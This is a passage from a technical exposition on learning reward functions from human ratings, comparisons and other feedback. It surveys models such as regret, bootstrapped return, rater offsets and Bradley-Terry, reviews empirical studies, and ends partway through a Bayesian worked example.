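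Comparisons between *fragments* of trajectories could in principle determine the reward of a single transition. Suppose the person chooses many times between a clip of the robot making the pile and an empty clip. They should choose the pile about half the time if it is worth 0, and almost always if it is worth 6. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof assumes that people's errors follow one exact formula, and that people judge a fragment by the sum of the rewards inside it. There is good evidence against the second assumption.

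### Reward, value and advantage

A person who watches one step might be judging any of three quantities. *Reward* is what the step itself is worth. *Value* is the expected future return from a state, here assuming that the robot acts as well as possible from then on. *Advantage* is how much better an action is than what the robot would otherwise do:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

In this formula, $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state, and $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is measured against the best available behaviour, so the best action has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage.

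Suppose the robot can also shove the toys under the sofa in a single step, which ends the task and is worth 2 to the person. With the original rewards and no discounting, the quantities come apart:

| Step | Reward | Value of the state it leads to | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the toys into a pile | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shove the toys under the sofa | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| Lift the pile into the box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
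| Abandon the pile | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Someone who judges by reward prefers shoving to gathering, but someone who judges by value or advantage prefers gathering. Shaping also changes the reward column, so the reward for making the pile depends on the shaping used. It doesn't change the advantages, because it lowers $Q^*$ and $V^*$ by the same amount in each state.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which of these quantities people use when they compare short clips, or *segments*. The usual assumption in RLHF is the *partial-return* model, in which the chance of choosing segment $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$ depends on the difference between their summed rewards:

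$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

The logistic function turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half, and large differences into near certainty. Knox and colleagues propose a *regret* model instead. The regret of a segment is the total of its advantages with the sign reversed, so it measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible:

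$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big], \qquad P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

They illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

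Another of their examples involves luck. An agent chooses between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky one, which is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risk is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Suppose people judge clips by partial return and never make errors. They will rank a win above the safe choice and the safe choice above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. The learner gets identical data in both cases, although the risky action is better only when the prize is 11.

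Under the regret model, people judge the decision and ignore how it turned out. With a prize of 11, gambling earns 0.5 on average, so both gambling clips have zero regret and the safe clip has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the safe clip has zero regret and both gambling clips have a regret of 0.5. These preferences therefore reveal which action is better. Preferences based on partial return would also reveal this if people made errors of exactly the right kind, because the frequency of their errors would show how far apart the rewards were. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can then carry more information than perfect ones.

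Partial return has another weakness in tasks that can end early. For example, a robot might lose 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect any comparison of partial returns between clips of equal length, but the robot now gains 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Because the shift changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets.

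Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to see what people actually do. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost small amounts for road surfaces and roadblocks and earned small amounts for coins. Participants learned these amounts by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

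The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typically assigning a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% to the option the person chose. Neither model predicts individual choices well, but among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. When there were few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often, while with large samples both models were good enough.

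These participants knew the dollar reward of every step but didn't choose by adding up the rewards. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the goal as the van's overall financial outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how researchers train them and present the question. The regret model also requires people to recognise the best course of action, which is difficult when the machine is meant to outperform them.

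### What the person expects to happen next

A person can only judge value or advantage by predicting the future, and the prediction may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot on a grid should reach some treasure quickly, with a penalty of 1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the treasure, and in the other it takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the first clip, but someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right may prefer the second.

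Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around but the person thinks it does. A learner using the regret model, which takes the person's beliefs to be correct, will conclude that there must be something valuable at the left edge. It has mistaken a false belief about the world for a goal. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model the choice as depending on the rewards in the clip plus the person's own estimate of what follows:

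$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

This quantity is the *bootstrapped return*. $V$ is whatever the person expects, right or wrong, and the learner estimates both $V$ and $r$ from the person's choices. In the example, the learner can attribute the preference for the left edge to $V$ and still estimate $r$ correctly. Marklund and Van Roy prove that separating $V$ from $r$ gives the right goals if some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures and the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following the first.

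Reward and value are hardest to tell apart when a person compares single transitions. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), rewards belong to states, and the person compares two single steps from the same state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so the answer depends only on what the person expects to follow each step. If the learner treats the answers as being about reward, then with unlimited data it learns a reward function equal to the person's value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

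Marklund and colleagues use a task with three states to show that rewarding a robot for reaching states that people rightly consider promising can be disastrous. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns no reward. Occasionally it can move to an intermediate state, for a reward of −1, and from there to a goal, for a large reward. It then returns to the common state.

Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that keeps going round the cycle receives 99 about every 102 steps, or just under 1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function assigns 5 to the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. Under the learned rewards, staying in that state forever yields 5 per step, while going round the cycle yields only about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

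Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value causes this failure if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this small task, though they expect similar failures wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and merely promising ones are easy to stay in. A real case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe an agent that trained on human comparisons of clips from the game and stalled at the top of the ladder. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top as an achievement in itself, although it was only progress toward the key.

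People's expectations also depend on how competent they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one. A labeller who prefers the cliff road because they overrate the car could teach it to drive off the edge.

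In the experiment, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p$ = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis also included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that beliefs about competence affect preferences, but its evidence about the size of the effect is weak.

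Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labellers who misjudged how often an agent would act at random on a grid with cliffs. When the agent never acted at random, labellers who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, while those who expected random actions half the time produced 3.47. When the agent acted at random half the time, accurate beliefs again gave the best result, but the return was only slightly better, at −7.36 compared with −8.45 for labellers who assumed perfect control. Accurate beliefs were best in three of the four conditions. The ideal judgement of a step therefore depends partly on how the agent will act afterwards.

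### Scores that depend on the learner's past

People who train an agent interactively have also seen its earlier behavior, which affects their scores. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers scored the dog on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same path, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

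The first step of that third round was the same for everyone. Workers scored it 9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if the dog had been fairly good, and −10.8 if the dog had been perfect. The same step earned a reward or a punishment depending on the dog's earlier behavior. If the score were a noisy report of the step's reward, that behavior should have made no difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback reports something like advantage, measured against the learner's current policy rather than the best one. The same mediocre action would therefore be an improvement for a badly behaved dog but a lapse for a well-behaved one. This would also explain why trainers tend to give less praise as a learner improves, since an action the learner always takes is no better than its usual behaviour. Their learning algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as this kind of advantage,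 and they used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

The data only roughly fit the idea that scores follow advantage. A fairly good dog that repeats its usual path has an advantage of zero, because it is doing no better or worse than usual, yet it received the lowest average score of all. Perhaps the workers were annoyed that two rounds of training had achieved nothing. The experiment is better evidence that scores depend on the learner's past than that they match the advantage formula.

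*People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people use scores to tell a learner which actions are right. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step along a path towards the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as a message learns the route, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible walks back and forth along the path and never goes inside. The owner could prevent this by penalising backward steps heavily enough, as potential-based shaping would require.

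The researchers tested whether people prevent it. In their first experiment, 39 people scored 24 steps on a three-by-three grid, each by a different virtual dog. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishments and treats to nothing. Of the 39, 36 gave scores that would let a dog walk in a circle and end with a net gain, judged by their own answers about what dogs prefer. On a scale where a shock was −1 and a treat was 1, one six-step loop through the forbidden garden earned a dog 1.20 on average.

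About two fifths of the participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. A similar number scored the *square* the dog stepped onto, praising any step onto the path, even a step backwards. Eleven of the 16 people in this second group had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house, so a misunderstanding of the task probably doesn't explain most of their scores.

Trainers remove some of the incentive to go in circles, but slowly. In a later experiment, people trained a single dog that improved over several days and then performed perfectly for seven. They reduced their rewards for correct steps over time, but not to zero. By the end, the six-step loop earned only 0.19 on average, which was not significantly different from zero, though Ho and colleagues note that other loops with a positive total reward may have remained. People seem to think about punishing one another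 in a similar way. *Punishment* reports experiments in which people expected a punishment that sent a message but took nothing from the offender to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

If Ho and colleagues are right, the scores are mainly evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind, not about reward. Teachers usually reward steps that match that policy and punish steps that don't, so a learner would do better to infer the policy from the scores. Their model of a learner that understands communication does this with Bayes' rule. On this view, the scores are evidence about the right action in each state, and a score of 1 for a correct step does not mean that the step is worth 1.

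### Episodes are not sums of their moments

A designer could avoid these problems by asking for one score for the whole session and letting the learner infer how much each step contributed. That requires a rule for how step scores combine, and the standard rule is that they add up to the session's score. Research on how people remember experiences suggests that this rule is often wrong.

Two well-known claims from this research are that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one (the *peak-end rule*), and that its length hardly matters (*duration neglect*). *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) reviews experiments in which people rated painful episodes with the same total pain. They rated an episode whose intensity rose through the levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 as worse than a constant 4, and the constant 4 as worse than the same levels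 in falling order. In Ariely's 1998 experiments, the trend towards the end was the best predictor of the rating. The peak, the final moment and the duration also mattered, so it is too strong to claim that people neglect duration completely.

Ariely and Zauberman played annoying sounds to 54 students, who rated each one from 0 to 100. Every sound contained the same ten five-second pieces in a different order. Sounds that grew louder towards the end averaged 81, and those that grew quieter averaged 51. Inserting short silences halved the gap, with averages of 74 and 59. Having people rate their annoyance continuously while they listened also weakened the effect of the order. When an experience is split into parts, people apparently judge it more by its average, and giving running scores may lead them to split it up themselves.

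Ariely and Zauberman use, as an illustration, a simple rule in which a person's rating is halfway between the average value of the moments and the value of the last one. Six moments worth 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 then get a rating of 7.75, and the same moments in reverse get 5.25, although both sequences average 6.5. The last moment counts seven times as much as any other. If people rated this way, a learner that assumes ratings are sums of step rewards would attribute too much reward to whatever the robot does last, such as a final flourish with the vacuum cleaner.

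For a cleaning robot, some of that extra weight on the ending may be justified, because the person has to live in the room as the robot leaves it and the rating could fairly reflect that future value. That explanation doesn't work for the sounds, since nothing followed the last five seconds. The listeners may have misremembered how unpleasant the sounds were overall, or they may prefer experiences that get better, in which case no sum of scores for separate moments could represent what they want.

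## Models of how a preference produces a rating or a choice

To use a score as evidence, a learner needs some idea of how people arrive at scores. If someone gives almost every room a 7, another 7 from them is weak evidence of how much they like the room. An *observation model* expresses this idea as a formula for the probability of each possible report given the true reward. The learner starts with a prior over possible rewards and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a *posterior*, which shifts probability toward the rewards that made the actual report more likely. All the formulas in use leave out some of what people do, and the learner will tend to attribute whatever is missing to chance or, worse, to the person's preferences.

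### A rating as reward plus noise

The simplest model is still the true reward plus a normally distributed error. Since some people are more generous than others, a common extension gives each rater an *offset*:

$$r_{ij} = \theta_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma_j^2)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true reward of item $i$, $b_j$ is how far rater $j$ tends to score above or below it, and $\sigma_j$ is how much that rater's scores vary. If the living room's true reward is 6.4 and $b_j$ is 1, the rater's scores will average 7.4 no matter how many they give.

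*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) applied this model to 63,199 grades that students in two online design courses gave each other. The true grades and the offsets are both unknown, and each is needed to work out the other. They can be estimated together because the grading overlaps, with each student grading five submissions and receiving grades from four classmates. To test the model, the researchers used a few submissions that had about 160 grades each. They repeatedly drew four of a submission's grades and tried to predict the average of all its grades.

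In the first course, taking the median of the four grades gave a typical error of 7.95 percentage points. Correcting for offsets reduced it to 5.42, and also giving each grader their own $\sigma_j$ reduced it only to 5.40. The second course showed the same pattern, with errors of 6.43, 4.84 and 4.81. The "true" grade in this test was the students' own average, so an error that all of them shared would count as correct. The model can't detect a shared error either, because it assumes that offsets average to zero across graders.

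The correction doesn't always help. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) reports that models of this kind did no better than simple baselines in another course, where inconsistent grading caused more of the error than offsets did. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) fitted a similar model to people's evaluations of reviews of scientific papers. When the evaluators were also reviewers, the variance of their offsets was 0.43 times the variance in quality, and that of the remaining term was 1.47 times the variance in quality, so quality explains about a third of the variance in a single score.

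*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) uses the same formula for papers submitted to a machine learning conference, but interprets the remaining term, $\varepsilon$, as the reviewer's own opinion rather than as error. That opinion may reflect different expertise or a different perspective. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, so if three members of a household disagree about the living room, a learner that averages out $\varepsilon$ may be removing carelessness or ignoring someone's taste.

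An offset moves all of a rater's scores by the same amount, so it can't describe someone who avoids extremes. Piech and colleagues found that students did avoid them, inflating the grades of weak work and deflating those of strong work. Adding a *stretch* $a_j$ for each rater allows for this:

$$r_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

A rater with a stretch of 0.5 and an offset of 3.5 gives scores of 5 and 8 to rooms worth 3 and 9. Standardising each person's ratings, as Kreutzer and colleagues did for ratings of translations, removes both the stretch and the offset if everyone rated work of similar quality.

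Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that people's scoring habits are often too irregular for a linear model, and that raters often give too few scores to estimate even two parameters per rater. They mention a conference organiser who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found that it generally did significant harm. Their own model assumes only that rater $j$ reports $f_j(\theta)$, where $f_j$ is an unknown increasing function. They proved that even under this assumption, scores carry information beyond each rater's ranking, contrary to what many researchers believed.

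Suppose session A is better than session B, and we randomly assign one to a lenient rater and the other to a strict one. The lenient rater would give A a 9 and B a 7, while the strict rater would give them 3 and 2. We therefore see either 9 for A and 2 for B, or 3 for A and 7 for B, and always trusting the higher score is right half the time. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap, for example

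$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{\text{gap}}{1 + \text{gap}}\Big).$$

The rule picks the higher score 94% of the time when the gap is 7, where the higher score is right, and 90% of the time when the gap is 4, where it is wrong. Overall, the rule is right about 52% of the time. They proved that a rule of this form always beats guessing, whatever the raters' functions are. The advantage here is tiny, so the result is more useful for correcting the theory than for grading robots.

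All the Gaussian models also allow scores beyond the ends of the scale. If a room is worth 9.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, they predict a score above the maximum of 10 about 31% of the time.

### A rating as a class

A *threshold model* treats a rating as one of several ordered classes. The person forms the same noisy impression, $\theta + \varepsilon$, but reports only which interval it falls in. If the cut-offs are $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$, the probability of the class between $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ is

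$$P(\text{class } k) = \Phi\Big(\frac{c_{k+1} - \theta}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{c_k - \theta}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a person calls a room "bad" below 4, "good" above 7 and "okay" in between. With $\sigma$ at 1, a room worth 6.4 has a 72% chance of "okay", a 27% chance of "good" and a 1% chance of "bad".

The cut-offs don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model can describe someone who almost never gives the top mark. But it can't separate a person's generosity from the quality of the rooms they see, because adding 1 to every reward and every cut-off leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also assumes that the cut-offs are fixed, whereas people's standards drift with the items they have just seen.

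Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method called R4 that learns from rating classes without cut-offs. An earlier method, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives class $i$ two boundaries, $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, and a probability proportional to

$$e^{-k(G - B_i)(G - B_{i+1})},$$

where $G$ is the predicted return of a trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. For any one class, this expression is largest when $G$ is halfway between the boundaries. Training therefore pulls all the trajectories in a class towards the same return, although someone might call both a spotless room and a fairly tidy one "good".

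R4 instead draws one trajectory from each class, predicts their returns and ranks them. Suppose it draws a bad, an okay and a good session, which have class numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the reward model ranks the okay session lowest and the bad one second, the ranks are 1, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and class number, (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so R4 uses a smooth approximation that lets a neural network learn from the loss.

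Kharyal and colleagues proved that a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it ranks every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. The proof assumes that people never put a trajectory in the wrong class, which amounts to a threshold model with $\sigma = 0$. The students who rated translations for Kreutzer and colleagues were far less consistent than this assumption requires.

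R4 nevertheless worked with real ratings. Eight people each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks, a reaching arm and a hopping robot. Each chose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12, sometimes with only one trajectory in a class. In both tasks, agents trained with R4 learned faster and earned higher returns than those trained with the earlier method ($p$ < 0.006). Participants rated their workload 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

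Kharyal and colleagues measured success by each task's built-in reward, not by what participants thought of the result. Participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar built-in rewards. The researchers take this as a sign that participants had preferences the built-in reward doesn't capture, but inconsistent raters would produce the same pattern.

### A choice between two options

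Most models of comparisons assume that the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference in their true rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write this family as

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F\Big(\frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $F$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The *Thurstone model*, from 1927, adds a normal error to the difference, as in the earlier theorem about scores and comparisons, so $F$ is $\Phi$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952, uses the logistic function instead:

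$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/\sigma}}$$

Suppose two sessions have true rewards of 7 and 5. If $\sigma$ is 1, the person chooses the better one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88%. If $\sigma$ is 4, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. The Thurstone model gives nearly the same probabilities if we multiply its $\sigma$ by about 1.7 to account for its differently shaped curve, so the choice between the two models is mostly a matter of convenience.

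Because only the difference in reward matters, two rooms worth 7 and 5 lead to the same choice probabilities as two rooms worth −93 and −95. Even unlimited comparisons would not show whether the person thinks the robot's work is excellent or terrible. Doubling every reward and $\sigma$ also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone determine neither the zero point nor the unit of reward.

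The formula can't describe a person who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also predicts almost no errors when the difference in reward is large, so it doesn't account for a distracted rater who sometimes clicks at random. And it assumes that the person compares rewards rather than, say, regrets.

For slider answers, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* models the intended position, from −1 to 1, as

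$$\psi = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{\alpha\,\delta},$$

cut off at either end. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it at which the person pushes the slider all the way. If $\delta$ is 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the sessions worth 7 and 5 lead to a position of 0.5, whereas a more restrained person with $\alpha$ at 1 would stop at 0.25. The model then adds normal noise and rounds to the nearest step on the slider. If the only steps are −1, 0 and 1, the slider becomes a choice with an "about equal" button.

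The researchers tested this with 18 people in one experiment and 14 in another. Participants watched videos of a robot serving a drink and answered ten questions for each combination of answer type and method of picking questions. Predictions learned from slider answers matched participants' answers to ten further slider questions better than predictions learned from plain choices did ($p$ < 0.001). But participants did not rate the trajectory that the robot would choose after learning significantly differently between the slider and plain choices, and they didn't find the slider more expressive.

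The noise was also high. The researchers set its standard deviation at 0.35 based on pilot trials, compared with 0.1 in their simulations. At that level, someone aiming for 0.5 would land on the wrong side of the centre about 8% of the time before rounding. The researchers suggest that the model may be inaccurate, in which case some of the "noise" would be behaviour it doesn't describe.

### Any behaviour as a choice from a set

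People also reveal preferences when they push a robot's arm aside or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring all such feedback under one formula. They treat whatever the person did as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $C$, and a *grounding function* $\psi$ translates each option into a robot trajectory:

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

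The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best. When the options are two trajectories, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. The table shows how Jeon and colleagues fit other behaviour into the formula.

| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
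|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two sessions | The two sessions | That session |
| Demonstrates the task | Every possible way of doing it | That way of doing it |
| Presses the off switch or leaves it alone | Press, don't press | What the robot has done so far, followed by standing still; the session it had planned |
| Praises or punishes | +1, −1 | The session the robot performed; the session the person expected |
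| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |

Under this model, praise means that a session was better than the person expected. If $\beta$ is 1 and a session is worth 7, a person who expected a 5 praises it 88% of the time, while a person who expected an 8 praises it only 27% of the time. People scored the virtual dogs in roughly this way.

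Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by showing that it assumes as little as possible about a person beyond how close their choices come to the best one on average. But its predictions can be odd because they depend on how the designer divides up the options. Suppose the person can put the toys in the box, worth 7, or under the sofa, worth 5. With $\beta$ at 1, the model predicts that they choose the box 88% of the time. If the designer lists ten spots under the sofa as separate options, each worth 5, the prediction drops to 42%, even though the person's preference for the box over the sofa hasn't changed.

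A score out of ten is also an awkward fit. The designer would have to invent a trajectory for each number to stand for, because someone who gives a 7 isn't choosing the best of ten trajectories. Jeon and colleagues' list includes praise and punishment but not numerical scores.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback across ten simulated environments, most of them involving walking robots or driving. They trained reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a group of similar situations) and comparisons between descriptions. For ratings and descriptions they minimised squared error, which is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise. For the other four they used the Bradley-Terry model.

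Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, and the two kinds based on descriptions generally did best. As the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. But that correlation did not reliably predict how well an agent performed. In one environment, agents using a reward model that correlated only weakly with the true reward did nearly as well as an expert. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single type in one environment but did no better than a typical one in another.

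A program, rather than people, generated all the feedback in this comparison from the environment's true reward. This gave descriptions an advantage, because each one was the average true reward of a cluster of situations. The noise was on a comparable scale for every type of feedback, whereas people find some types much harder to give than others. The study therefore shows how much an algorithm could learn from each type if people were equally good at giving all of them.

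### The wrong set of options

When a person compares two clips, the learner has a record of both options, but for most other behaviour it has to infer what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

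The error can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person prefers. Suppose the toy box is locked, so the person pushes the toys under the sofa to keep them out of the fireplace. The robot doesn't know about the lock and doesn't consider the fireplace, so it assumes the person chose the sofa over the box. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the box is worth 7 and the sofa 5, or the reverse. With $\beta$ at 1, the choice makes it 88% sure that the person prefers the sofa. But the person chose the sofa only because it was better than the fireplace, so the choice is no evidence of whether they prefer it to the box.

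Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind on grids with patches of lava. They measured *regret*, here the return a robot lost compared with one that knew the true options. In the worst case, as with the locked toy box, the best option was missing from the person's set but present in the robot's, and the person had options that the robot didn't consider. Average regret in this case was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7. When the robot's set included all the person's options plus the best option, which the person lacked, average regret was only 0.23.

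The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tested, so a wrong set of options usually did no harm, but it was occasionally disastrous. They tentatively recommend assuming a set that is too large rather than too small. In the toy example, adding the fireplace to the robot's set would let the robot learn that the person doesn't want toys burned, though it wouldn't correct the robot's belief about the box. The simulated people always picked the best option open to them, so the experiments don't show what happens when people also make mistakes.

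### The wrong noise level

Designers often set $\beta$ to 1 without measuring it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is risky if people are less reliable than that value implies. Suppose a learner is given the values of the two earlier sessions, 7 and 5, but not which session has which value. The person's $\beta$ is 0.25, so they choose the worse session 38% of the time. After one wrong choice, a learner that uses the correct $\beta$ assigns a 62% probability to the wrong answer, while one that assumes $\beta$ is 1 assigns 88%. After two wrong choices in a row, the figures are 73% and 98%.

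Assuming a $\beta$ that is too low is safer than assuming one that is too high. The learner still moves in the right direction when the person is right. Ghosal and colleagues proved that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. But the learner needs more data when it assumes a lower $\beta$, and it learns nothing if it assumes $\beta$ is zero.

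The mistake would matter less if comparisons were the only evidence and rewards could take any size, because the learner could scale all the rewards to fit without changing the best policy. It does harm when something else fixes the size of the rewards, as the known values 7 and 5 do here, or when the learner combines different kinds of feedback, because $\beta$ then determines how much each kind counts. Demonstrations can be clumsy because robots are hard to control, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives as a reason to use comparisons. Using a single $\beta$ for demonstrations and comparisons would give the clumsy movements too much weight.

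A wrong value of $\beta$ can also lead a robot to ask the wrong questions. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for both underestimated how useful comparisons were and chose worse questions as a result. So the advice to guess low does not hold for every use of $\beta$. Even when people were equally reliable at both, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low values of $\beta$ and less informative at high ones. At low values, a demonstrator can produce any of a huge number of uninformative trajectories, while a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers.

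Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback. They tested this with seven people, who moved through a grid with deliberately unreliable controls and compared trajectories. The estimated values improved learning from demonstrations and helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. They made little difference when the robot learned from comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

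In simulations, an estimated $\beta$ also partly made up for some systematic errors, such as short-sightedness, but not for optimism about how events would turn out. A learner can use this single measure of reliability to trust a person less, but not to work out in which direction the person errs.

Estimating $\beta$ in this way requires feedback on rewards that the researchers already know. They told people what to value in the grid and then recorded how often people's answers matched those values. People may be more or less reliable when they judge by their own preferences, for example about their living room.

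## Learning from noisy ratings, with a worked example

With enough ratings, a learner can do without an observation model. The simplest kind of reinforcement learner keeps a running average for each outcome and updates it after the $n$th score, $r_n$:

$$Q_n = Q_{n-1} + \frac{1}{n}\,(r_n - Q_{n-1})$$

If each score is the true reward plus an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the error in the average of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$. That is 2 after one score, 0.2 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000. Methods that adjust a policy directly also tolerate this noise. Most of them work with the expected reward, as Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) note in *Active Reward Learning*, and errors with mean zero leave the expected reward unchanged. The noise makes each update less precise but doesn't change the average update.

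Noise in choices averages out too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a learner that compares every pair of $m$ responses once and scores each response by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and true rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the top-scoring response's true reward and the highest true reward shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

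With unlimited, independent, unbiased scores, a learner that uses Bayes' rule reaches the same answer, because its prior counts for less with every new score. But if a cleaning session takes two minutes to watch, scoring it 100 times takes more than three hours. The later scores would hardly be independent, since the person would remember the earlier ones.

### Two outcomes and five ratings

Suppose the robot can leave the living room in one of two states, outcome A or outcome B. The person has rated A once, giving it a 9, and B four times, with an average of 8. The learner's prior for each outcome's true reward is a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 4. The noise in a single rating has a known variance of 4.

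For a prior with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and $n$ ratings with average $\bar r$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives

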